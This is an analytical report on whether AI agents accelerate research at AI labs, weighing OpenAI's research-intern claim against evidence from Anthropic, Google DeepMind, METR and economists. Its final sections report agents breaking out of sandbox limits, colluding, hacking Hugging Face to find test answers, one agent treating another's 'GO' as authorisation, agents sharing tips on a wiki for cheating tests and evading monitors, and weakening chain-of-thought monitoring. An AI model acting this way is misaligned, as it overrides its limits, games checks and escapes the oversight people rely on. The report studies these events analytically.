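| Complements | 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| In between (the simple model) | 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| Close substitutes | 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes because Kwa starts from the amount of code that people actually wrote. If code and other work are complements, researchers respond to faster coding by spending more time on other work. To have still produced eight times as much code, they would have needed agents that made coding enormously faster, which would also free a great deal of time for other work. If the two are close substitutes, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up would produce the same amount of code.

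This stability is partly luck, as Kwa acknowledges in the title. The assumed elasticity has little net effect on the estimated uplift when the rise is close to e², about 7.4. For a threefold rise, the same formulas give an uplift of about 1.9 with an elasticity of 0.5 and about 1.6 with an elasticity of 2.

The model also shows the problem with assuming that research needs thinking and code in fixed proportions. If it did, and coding had taken half of researchers' time, code output could at most double, however fast the agents were. An eightfold rise means that researchers now use more code for each idea or that the new lines are worth less than the old ones.

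Kwa adjusts the estimate for the second possibility. Agents may speed up unimportant code more than important code, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to between about 2.3 and 2.7. Agents may also use more lines of code for the same work. In METR's trial with open-source developers in early 2025, developers added about 1.8 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI, although the sample was small and the true figure could be from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by 1.8 gives 4.4, which lowers the estimated uplift to about two.

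People also use AI to write code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another, and a reworking of a project's entire statistical method for a single check. People may spend more time coding because it has become more fun, too. Kwa still thinks researcher uplift at Anthropic is probably above two, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate.

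His colleague Nate Rush finds an uplift of two plausible but objects to concluding so much from one metric. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic's contributors produce closer to 2.5 times as much real code as before. Under Kwa's simple model, that would mean an uplift of 1.6. Rush's objection seems right, since the conclusion depends heavily on the discounts for wordiness and low-value code, which nobody has measured for current models.

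The same objection is stronger for OpenAI. An eightfold rise in its code would also give 2.8 in the simple model, but the eightfold figure comes from a reader's impression of a chart, and OpenAI may count code differently from Anthropic. Experiments also levelled off, which is another reason to suspect that the new code adds less to research than the old code did.

### Why overall progress rises less than researcher uplift

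Research at these companies needs chips as well as people, so researchers who work twice as fast will not improve the models twice as fast. For the relation between the two, Kwa uses a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

overall speed-up = researcher uplift^0.55 × growth in computing power^0.45

With the same computing power as before, an uplift of about 3.5 doubles the overall speed. Kwa guesses that AI would double the pace of research and development at roughly this uplift, and thinks researchers could reach it within a year or so of his note.

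In the worked example, the formula converts an uplift of 1.67 into an overall speed-up of about 1.3 (1.67^0.55). If coding and experiments took no time, the uplift would be 2.5 and the overall speed-up about 1.7. Both results are illustrations, not estimates for OpenAI, because the 60 per cent, the threefold speed-up and the exponents are all assumptions.

For Anthropic, Kwa's central estimate of a 2.5 uplift also implies an overall speed-up of about 1.7, while Rush's discounts give an uplift of 1.6, which implies an overall speed-up of about 1.3. The two colleagues therefore differ less on overall progress than on how much faster researchers work.

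Growth in computing power is a serious confounder. Kwa says that computing power is tripling every year, which under the formula would by itself multiply the combined input to research by about 1.6 (3^0.45). In the worked example, that is more than the agents contribute. Even a large increase in inputs may not speed up progress, because the next improvement may be harder to find than the last.

### "Meaningfully accelerating"

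In September, OpenAI wrote that its findings fitted a broader impression among many employees that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but warned in the same paragraph that the overall pace of progress would probably not keep up with its metrics.

The two statements are compatible. If research went 1.3 times as fast overall, OpenAI would finish in ten months what used to take 13. Most people would call that meaningful, though it would be much smaller than a tenfold rise in agent use. The warning is better supported because it follows from the bottlenecks in almost any research process, while the statement about acceleration rests on activity figures and employees' beliefs.

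Employees can badly misjudge whether AI has sped up their work. The developers in METR's early-2025 trial thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had slowed them down by about 20 per cent. Kwa attributes this partly to inexperience with AI, which is hardly a problem at OpenAI, and agents have improved enormously since then. But the trial still shows that people can be wrong about whether AI is speeding them up or slowing them down. METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a risk report, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately.

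Even so, agents very likely sped up OpenAI's research to some extent. They complete many several-hour tasks without help, researchers take fewer technical problems to their colleagues, and the number of experiments was rising at least until August. The size of the effect is less certain. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd judged that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to greatly accelerate progress. OpenAI's September data fit that judgement well, but they would also fit a somewhat larger effect.

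### What would settle it

Todd considers an upward curve in benchmark results the clearest sign of acceleration. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one score, makes such a curve easier to spot. But progress can speed up for reasons unrelated to agents. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index began to increase about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, long before OpenAI's researchers relied on agents. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

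An index for a single company is even harder to interpret because it covers few models. After METR published its assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew the main chart in *dprkay's Shortform*. The same scores could look like a steady acceleration or like one large jump followed by a more modest one, depending on which models the chart included. dprkay also noted that Anthropic had been hiring, and that a better agent should take months to affect the scores because researchers have to learn to use it and then train the next model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's own results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the method of analysis. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant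 model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

A more direct measure would be how much computing power OpenAI needs to train a model to a fixed level of capability. This excludes the effect of larger training runs, which can raise benchmark scores without better ideas. If Amodei's estimate of a fourfold gain a year is right, the computing power needed normally halves every six months. If research went 1.3 times as fast, it would halve about every four and a half months. That six-week difference would be hard to detect from two or three flagship models, so OpenAI would do better to train a small model every month with its best current methods and publish the trend. Small models would miss improvements that work only at scale. The trend also would not show how much of the gain came from agents, since new staff and more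 chips for experiments also speed up the search for better methods.

To isolate the agents' contribution, OpenAI could assign similar projects at random to researchers with and without agents, then compare how long they take to reach the same result. Few researchers would agree to work without agents now. Kwa says METR could not run a new trial of this kind because developers were too attached to using AI. OpenAI could more easily choose at random which teams get a new model first. Each such trial would measure only the gain from one model to the next, but several would show whether the gains were growing.

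Sharing chips could make the result of even a well-run trial misleading. Suppose two groups of 50 researchers share enough computing power for 1,000 experiments a month. If the group with the better agents prepares its experiments sooner and runs 600, only 400 are left for the other group. The trial would show a 50 per cent advantage, although the company was running no more experiments than before. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to give each group a fixed share of the chips. It would then also learn how much agents can add when computing power does not grow.

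## What evidence from outside OpenAI shows

OpenAI supplied nearly all the evidence for its own claim. Its rivals Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published comparable figures on their own research, and METR has tested agents from several companies on tasks that OpenAI did not choose. This outside evidence helps show whether agents of this generation can do work that takes people days, and whether laboratories that rely on them have sped up, but it does not measure OpenAI's intern directly.

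### Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reported that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before early 2025. The figure doesn't measure how independently Claude worked, because engineers could have directed and reviewed every line it wrote.

Anthropic also gives each new model the same task. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

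Anthropic warns that the 52-fold improvement depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it is not a speed-up of real training. An improvement of that size would take nearly three years at the fourfold yearly gain that Amodei estimated for whole laboratories. The models can be fairly compared with each other because they all started from the same code. But the task provides little evidence about work that takes days, because Anthropic gives no figure for what a person could achieve in a week.

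Another of Anthropic's experiments comes much closer to OpenAI's definition. Agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Anthropic measured progress as the share closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week, or about ten workdays between them. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, equal to 100 eight-hour workdays, at a cost of about $18,000.

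People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. Read leniently, OpenAI's definition only requires an agent to complete some tasks that take a few days. By that standard, Anthropic had a research intern months before OpenAI announced one. But this was a single project in which the agents could check their score as they worked, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

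Anthropic's evidence on research judgement is weaker. It chose 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude judge, given the outcome of each session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 per cent of the time. The models may therefore be useful as a second opinion when a project is going badly, but letting them choose every step would usually make a good researcher's work worse.

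### From a fourfold survey answer to overall speed

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

The effect on the company's overall progress depends on how researcher productivity converts into progress, which nobody has measured. Under the formula in Kwa's note on researcher uplift, progress doubles when researchers become about 3.5 times as productive. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety research group Redwood Research cites a public forecasting model in which doubling progress would require roughly an eightfold acceleration of labour. Redwood also considers whether Anthropic means that progress would double only when its survey answer reaches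 40, and asks Anthropic to explain its reasoning.

If the relation has the same mathematical form in each case, a true fourfold uplift would make overall progress about 2.1 times as fast under Kwa's formula, 1.6 times as fast under the eightfold requirement and 1.3 times as fast under the 40-fold one. So even a perfectly accurate survey couldn't establish whether Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled or risen by about 30%.

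Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, are more restrained than the survey. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model remained well below its human researchers and engineers, and that its effect on the pace of internal research was "in line with current trends". The company had reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5, and in both cases reported that METR's outside testing was consistent with its conclusion. The models could still be speeding up research, because the trend may already include help from earlier models. METR's November estimates for Anthropic range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate of progress, which is consistent with either a small effect or a large one.

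### Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. The finding is in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report on the model of that name. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

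The 88 per cent figure helps in interpreting Anthropic's 80 per cent, because a laboratory can have AI write most of its code and still need people for nearly nine changes in ten.

A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, seemed to take a different view. In an interview from 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

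The two statements can both be true, because AI can contribute a great deal to progress without speeding it up. Suppose a laboratory's capability index has risen by ten points a year for several years. If improvements are getting harder to find, people working without AI might now add only seven. Agents that contribute the other three are a major factor, but the index still rises in a straight line. A company can also release more often without progressing faster, by shipping the same yearly progress in smaller steps.

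The explanations for Argon's performance are harder to reconcile. If Kavukcuoglu's "recent gains" include the model's above-trend score, the October account attributes them to computing power and organisation, while he attributes much of them to AI. The speakers also had different incentives. A company has reason to show in a safety report that AI has not begun to accelerate its own development, and it can use an interview to show how advanced its tools are. The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on a measured trend.

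In October, Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration, even though it has strong models, plenty of chips and researchers who use agents heavily. OpenAI may use agents more effectively, but its rising agent hours and token bills do not establish that.

### More code, few more releases

Ordinary software companies provide a larger sample. *MIT与沃顿研究：AI编码智能体显著提升代码量但发布版本仅增20%* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, summarises a working paper by three economists at MIT and the Wharton School. They followed 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026 and estimated how output changed after the developers adopted AI tools.

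| Output | Change with AI autocomplete | Change with agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% |
| Proposed code changes | Not given | +65% |
| Software releases | +10% | +20% |

The gain shrinks at each step towards a finished product. The economists attribute this to review, integration and distribution, which still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, so extra code does very little to make up for a shortage of reviewers. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) reports the same pattern from a study of more than 700 software firms. Anthropic has also found that human code review has become a bottleneck.

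An increase of 741 per cent is about 8.4 times as much code, close to the eightfold rises at Anthropic and, on one reader's estimate, at OpenAI. Under Kwa's simplest model, that would imply an uplift of about 2.9, but the developers' releases rose only 1.2-fold. Releases differ from research results, and an experiment needs no customers or app store. Releases may also have become larger. Still, the comparison shows that an eightfold rise in code can lead to a much smaller rise in what reaches users.

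### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known independent measure of how long a task an agent can handle. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then has a model attempt them and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. A model with a horizon of 12 hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person 12 hours. Because the horizon is measured in human working time, the model itself may finish such a task in an hour.

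In Anthropic's summary of METR's results, the horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The horizon had been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least" 16 hours, because it was running out of tasks long enough to test the model.

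The trend makes OpenAI's claim more believable. A time horizon that doubles every four months from 12 hours in March 2026 reaches 24 hours, or three workdays, in July and about 34 hours in September. At that rate, a leading model would complete half of METR's three-day tasks unaided before OpenAI's deadline. But this extrapolates into a range that METR could barely measure in the spring.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* extrapolates much further, to a horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview. This is the essay's own estimate, not a METR result. The essay also cites more useful evidence from Anthropic's tests, where the model completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. Three tasks are too few to establish a success rate, but they are longer than the tasks in OpenAI's definition.

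OpenAI's own data give a much lower number than METR's 16 hours. In October 2026 its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without intervention. These were real requests from researchers, and the result implies that agents succeeded unaided half the time on tasks of only about two or three hours. That is at most a fifth of METR's figure, even though OpenAI had newer models by then than those in METR's spring results.

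Part of the difference between OpenAI's and METR's figures comes from how they account for help. OpenAI doesn't count a task as unaided if someone intervened, even unnecessarily, whereas nobody intervenes in METR's tasks. The rest probably comes from the tasks themselves. METR's come with complete instructions and an outcome that a program can check, while a researcher's request may depend on last week's meeting or an undocumented quirk of the company's code. METR's figure is therefore more relevant to whether agents can do three-day tasks, and OpenAI's to how often they do so in practice.

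The time horizon has two other limitations. Scoring each attempt as a pass or a failure loses information when one answer can be slightly better than another. And METR does not set a budget for the agent's tokens and experiments, which matters more as agents come to cost nearly as much as people.

### Research projects that last for days

A direct test of longer work had discouraging results. The trade publication R&D World describes an experiment in which agents ran research projects over several days with a budget for tokens and computing power. They could check their remaining money and time at any moment but used both badly. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the work again. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days and could do nothing with the roughly 100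 hours left.

Before the experiment, two thirds of the coauthors surveyed said that the software around the model might explain a failed run. The team therefore repeated one experiment with Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and saw nearly all the same failures. This is the closest outside check on OpenAI's system in the months before the announcement. But managing a whole project for a week is more than the definition of an intern requires. A supervisor who checked once a day would have noticed the overspending, so the result is mainly evidence against the idea that these agents could already work as automated researchers.

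### The NanoGPT speedrun

METR used the NanoGPT speedrun to test whether agents can improve methods that experts have already worked hard on. Participants in this public contest try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight high-end chips. They may change almost anything about the method, and each record builds on the one before. Some of the ideas have spread to much larger models. For example, Muon, a method for adjusting a model during training, came from the contest's third record, and the developers of Kimi K2 later adopted it.

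In an April 2026 analysis, METR classified the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. METR used Claude Code to help rate each idea's originality and identify its source.

Most of the speedup came from simple ideas. Shallow and moderate changes, such as switching to a newer software library, multiplied the speed by about 21, and deeper ideas multiplied it by about another 1.5. In the first 20 records, contributors mostly brought in techniques from elsewhere, and only Muon was a new invention. A third of the later records came from new inventions.

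Four records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated none of the ideas behind them as deep, but one agent found that the compiled program had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. Four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, and METR notes that these four closely resemble a random sample of recent human records. The contest's history also omits failed attempts, so nobody can tell how much computing power or human guidance the agents needed.

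### The expenditure horizon

METR addressed those gaps in July 2026 by running agents on the speedrun itself. It proposed measuring an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. With a smaller budget the agent achieves more than the person, and with a larger one it achieves less.

The measure requires an estimate of what human progress costs. METR interviewed two prolific contributors, who had spent about 140 hours on six records that together saved 9.8 per cent of the training time. It also had a language model estimate the effort behind the other records, and raised those estimates because the model's figures for the six known records were too low. METR concluded that each 1 per cent improvement took about 16 hours of work, which comes to $2,400 at $150 an hour, and rounded this to $2,500.

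METR then started six models from record 78, which was set in March 2026 and took about 86 seconds to train. Each agent could use 32 chips and spend up to $10,000 over five days. Afterwards METR re-ran the agents' solutions many times, because training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions will find some that only look faster.

| Model | Improvement that held up | Expenditure horizon | Share of the improvement worth keeping |
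|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | $3,300 | About 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | $2,300 | About 50% |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | None | $0 | None |

The last column gives the judgement of the contest's maintainer, who rejected some changes as too closely fitted to this one target. One of these froze part of the model just before it reached the required accuracy. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads its data, but called most of the changes "fiddling with knobs".

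At $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of a person's work, or nearly three workdays. That is close to "a few days", but it depends heavily on the estimate of what a 1 per cent improvement costs people. If the cost is $1,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon for Opus 4.8 drops to $120, less than an hour's pay. If it is $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400, or 12 workdays. Experiments also accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of most agents' spending, and METR thinks its set-up was inefficient. The ranking of the models and the small size of their improvements are more reliable than the dollar figures. All six models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the test shows what agents could do shortly before OpenAI's announcement, not what its researchers had by September.

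### The apple-picking model

If an agent can do three days' worth of optimisation for less than a person would cost, running it ten times may not produce 30 days' worth. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR explain why in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), which compares the possible improvements to a method with apples on a tree. Agents pick faster than people but reach only the lower branches, whereas people can reach every apple.

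In their formula, λ (lambda) is the share of apples within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples:

apples remaining = λ·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·e^(−r_H·x_H)

The first term covers the low apples, which both the agent and people can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick. Suppose the agent can reach 40 per cent of the apples and finds them ten times as fast as a person for the same money (λ = 0.4, r_A = 0.5, r_H = 0.05). The table shows the share of apples picked when the whole budget goes to either the agent or people.

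| Budget | Agents only | People only |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35% | 18% |
| 8 | 39% | 33% |
| 16 | 40% | 55% |

Agents pick far more apples than people on a small budget, but people overtake them at a budget of about ten units. The best plan is to spend the first 3.6 units on agents and the rest on people. With a budget of 16 units, agents and people together pick about 64 per cent of the apples this way, more than either could alone.

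Existing experiments fit the early part of this pattern. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent improve the training of a small model for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to reach the target by roughly 11 per cent. Karpathy had not found these changes by hand, but did not consider them groundbreaking. From what they call a very loose reading of such evidence, Cunningham and Shetty estimate in one passage that agents in March 2026 could match about a week of professional work, and in another passage around a month. METR's later measurement of 22 hours is lower than both. Under the model, one reason is that record 78 already included improvements by agents, which had found some of the easier ones.

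The evidence that agents stall is mixed. In METR's speedrun test, most agents gained quickly and then levelled off, but the newer models kept finding improvements as spending rose into the thousands of dollars. Each doubling of the budget added roughly as much as the last, so the improvement per extra dollar still fell steeply.

### What it predicts when a laboratory adds agent hours

In the example, doubling the agents' budget from 8 to 16 gains less than one percentage point. If OpenAI's rise from 3.1 to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher came from running the same AI models for longer on the same problems, the apple-tree model predicts very little extra progress. A stronger AI model would restore the gains for a while. If it could reach 50 per cent of the apples instead of 40, another tenth of the apples would become available, minus any of those that people had already picked.

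Progress would then come in jumps after each new AI model, with slower stretches in between. In Kwa's approach, by contrast, AI makes researchers faster for as long as they use it. Cunningham and Shetty expect the jumps to be less distinct in practice, because companies release models often and every human discovery creates new easy improvements for agents to find. That is reasonable, but it makes their model hard to test against a laboratory's overall progress.

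Extra agent hours can be worth more than the model suggests if researchers spread them over new problems. The gains should also differ between parts of AI development. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well at improving prompts and the software around an AI system, where tests are cheap and quick. They expect less in pre-training, the long first stage of training on large amounts of text, where testing an idea at full scale is expensive. The model also leaves out agents that help people with their own work, which is how OpenAI's researchers mostly use them. An agent that debugs a researcher's experiment acts more as a tool for that researcher than as a competitor for the same improvements.

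Agents could keep improving without people only if each generation's improvement led to a larger one in the next. On METR's measure, each doubling of the time horizon would have to produce more than one further doubling in the next generation. That depends on how many easy improvements remain just beyond what agents can do now, which nobody knows.

The table sets out which measurements bear on each half of OpenAI's case. None of them used OpenAI's researchers' own tasks.

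| Who measured | What | Whose data | Tasks of a few days? | Overall speed of research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of code, staff survey, optimisation task | Its own | No | Weakly |
| Anthropic | Agents on an open safety problem | Its own | Yes, one project | No |
| Google DeepMind | Capability trend, share of code changes needing a person | Its own | No | Yes, no significant speed-up |
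| Economists at MIT and Wharton | Code and releases after developers adopted AI | 100,000 developers | No | Only for software |
| METR | Time horizon | METR's tasks, timed with people | Yes, up to about two days | No |
| Team covered by R&D World | Research projects lasting several days | Its own runs | Yes, mostly failures | No |
| METR | Originality of speedrun records | Public contest | No | Weakly |
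| METR | Expenditure horizon | Its own agent runs and two interviews | Yes, for one kind of task | Weakly |

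## What went wrong in summer 2026 and how OpenAI restricted its agents

Seven weeks before OpenAI announced its research intern, it discovered that a group of its own agents had broken into its research systems and attacked another company. The agents were models taking a security test, not the coding agents that researchers direct during the day, and OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it applies to its customers' agents. The episode still bears on the intern claim because OpenAI's definition describes agents working "under human direction", and these agents worked for days before anyone in charge understood what they were doing.

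### From the first warning to the break-in

The trouble began in May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), during training runs for research models that the company did not plan to release. OpenAI had given many of the agents in these runs no internet access and no way to communicate with one another, but they found ways to get both and began to share what they learned. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. When heavy agent activity overloaded a shared service and caused an outage in early July, the people who responded did not recognize the significance of what the team had noticed. They closed the gaps they knew about and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI resumed its security tests.

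In the test behind the July attack, agents have to break into pieces of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no known solution, but the agents rarely gave up. By 8 July they were in contact again. Over the next few days, some of them looked for answers on other companies' systems. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93 per cent were among the 198 unsolved ones.

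Many of the agents already had the correct answer. They kept going because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it, so the attack did not raise their scores. Agents face the same pressure in ordinary research. A researcher who asks an agent to make a training run 10 per cent faster may not know that this is impossible, and an agent that cheats instead of reporting failure will return a false result. OpenAI says it is now training agents to recognise broken or impossible tasks and to stop or ask for clarification.

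Some agents read the messages and declined to take part. One agent paused because its instructions did not cover attacking an outside company, then continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. In its written reasoning, it described the message as authorisation, although the other agent had no authority to give it.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Three days later, an alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity. By then, agents had gained administrator access to a group of its research computers. Staff connected the two events on 20 July. In its first public account the next day, OpenAI (2026) said it was tightening controls "at the cost of research velocity". It then deactivated the research model that had done most of the damage.

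OpenAI already monitored most of its internal coding agents by having AI systems check their written reasoning, but it had not run these monitors on the security tests. When it later ran its current monitors on the records, it found that they would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That result probably overstates how well the monitors work, because OpenAI had since improved them to catch the behaviour seen in July. They may do worse on misconduct that nobody has seen yet.

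### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that runs agents' code during training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. The company did far less reinforcement learning (RL) while teams adapted their work to the new environment. It also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August, but some smaller experimental runs were still waiting as of 1 September.

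OpenAI added more restrictions on 7 August because of a separate concern about GPT-6 Astra, which had played no part in the July attack. New tests of Astra showed such strong hacking skills that OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

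Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading laboratory had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a good sign. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view that pacing means laboratories give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than waiting for a fixed period. OpenAI's approach partly fits this description because it reviewed workloads one by one and held back the largest run until new requirements were in place. But OpenAI also wrote the requirements and decided when it had met them.

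### The incident that OpenAI had not disclosed

On 5 September, the day before it announced the research intern, OpenAI acknowledged a further incident. For about two months, its agents had used a nearly dormant German programming wiki as a message board, where they exchanged tips on cheating in tests and avoiding human monitors. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that independent researchers found more than 15,000 edits by the agents. When the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others.

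OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it and revealed that the company's leaders had known for weeks. The company said it had regarded the wiki as a case of misalignment like others it had already shared, whereas the Hugging Face attack was a security breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts this distinction as real and notes that the wiki does not fit neatly into the European Union's reporting categories either. OpenAI may therefore have had no clear duty to report it, but that is a weaker reason for staying silent after July, when the public was trying to work out whether the Hugging Face attack was an isolated case.

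A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had found signs of the agents on a dozen more websites. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary procedure, together with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

The post announcing the research intern discusses Hugging Face but not the wiki. It details researchers' token bills, but the wiki incident matters more for judging whether people control the agents. The omission makes the absence of other reported problems weaker evidence that none occurred, though it doesn't make the post's figures on agent use wrong.

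### Where the computing power went

OpenAI also reported a rare measurement of how restricting one model affects a laboratory's use of GPUs. In the week after the August restrictions on Astra, the allocation of GPUs to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent in the RL workloads the company analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall.

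These three percentages are enough to work out the relative sizes. If A is Astra's allocation before the restrictions and O is that of all other models, then:

0.172 × O = 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so O ≈ 2.9 × A

The table sets Astra's earlier allocation at 100 units.

| Models | Before 7 August | A week later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class | 100 | 41 | −59 |
| All others | 293 | 343 | +50 |
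| Total | 393 | 384 | −9, or about 2% |

Astra's share of the total fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, but the total barely changed. OpenAI concludes that computing power is flexible and will be put to other uses when a company restricts one. Its researchers also ran a record number of experiments per person in August, which suggests that the restrictions redirected more work than they stopped.

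Use of other models might have risen that week even without the restrictions, because teams were still bringing their work back after the July shutdown. If half the rise was recovery of this kind, the restrictions moved only about 43 per cent of Astra's lost allocation to other models. The starting point was also unusual, because Astra's use had already dropped in July and most of its RL runs between 20 July and 6 August tested the new safety and security measures. The 59.2 per cent therefore does not measure how much ordinary Astra training OpenAI gave up.

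Chips that move at short notice may also do less useful work. If the 50 units that moved to other models produced only half as much useful research there, the company would have lost nearly 9 per cent of its RL research to the restrictions, rather than 2 per cent. The actual loss could be larger if the Astra experiments were the most valuable ones, or smaller if researchers had good alternatives ready.

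The July shutdown closed a service that many models shared, so researchers could not avoid it by switching models, and total RL use fell sharply. Restrictions on a shared environment can evidently slow a laboratory in a way that restrictions on a single model do not, at least until teams adapt.

Moving work to weaker models in August served OpenAI's aim of keeping a model with dangerous hacking skills out of insufficiently secure environments. It would have done little to slow AI progress, because a researcher who can't test a new training schedule on Astra can test it on another model and apply the result to Astra's successor. A pause meant to slow the whole laboratory would have to limit its total computing power or specify how it may use the freed chips. One option would be to reserve them for alignment research, though OpenAI has not said how much of the shifted capacity went there.

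### "An Alien Mind"

Much of *An Alien Mind*, the essay Pachocki published with the announcement, is about the monitoring that OpenAI's new restrictions depend on. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers or acts. OpenAI rewards the model for the outcome and tries not to reward or punish the steps, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide a bad plan. In July, investigators saw from these steps that some agents had described the attack as outside their task while they carried it out.

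Pachocki writes that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less, and gives three causes. First, agents now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other agents and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and controlling what they write. Third, they can do more without writing anything down, so a monitor may find no trace of a plan.

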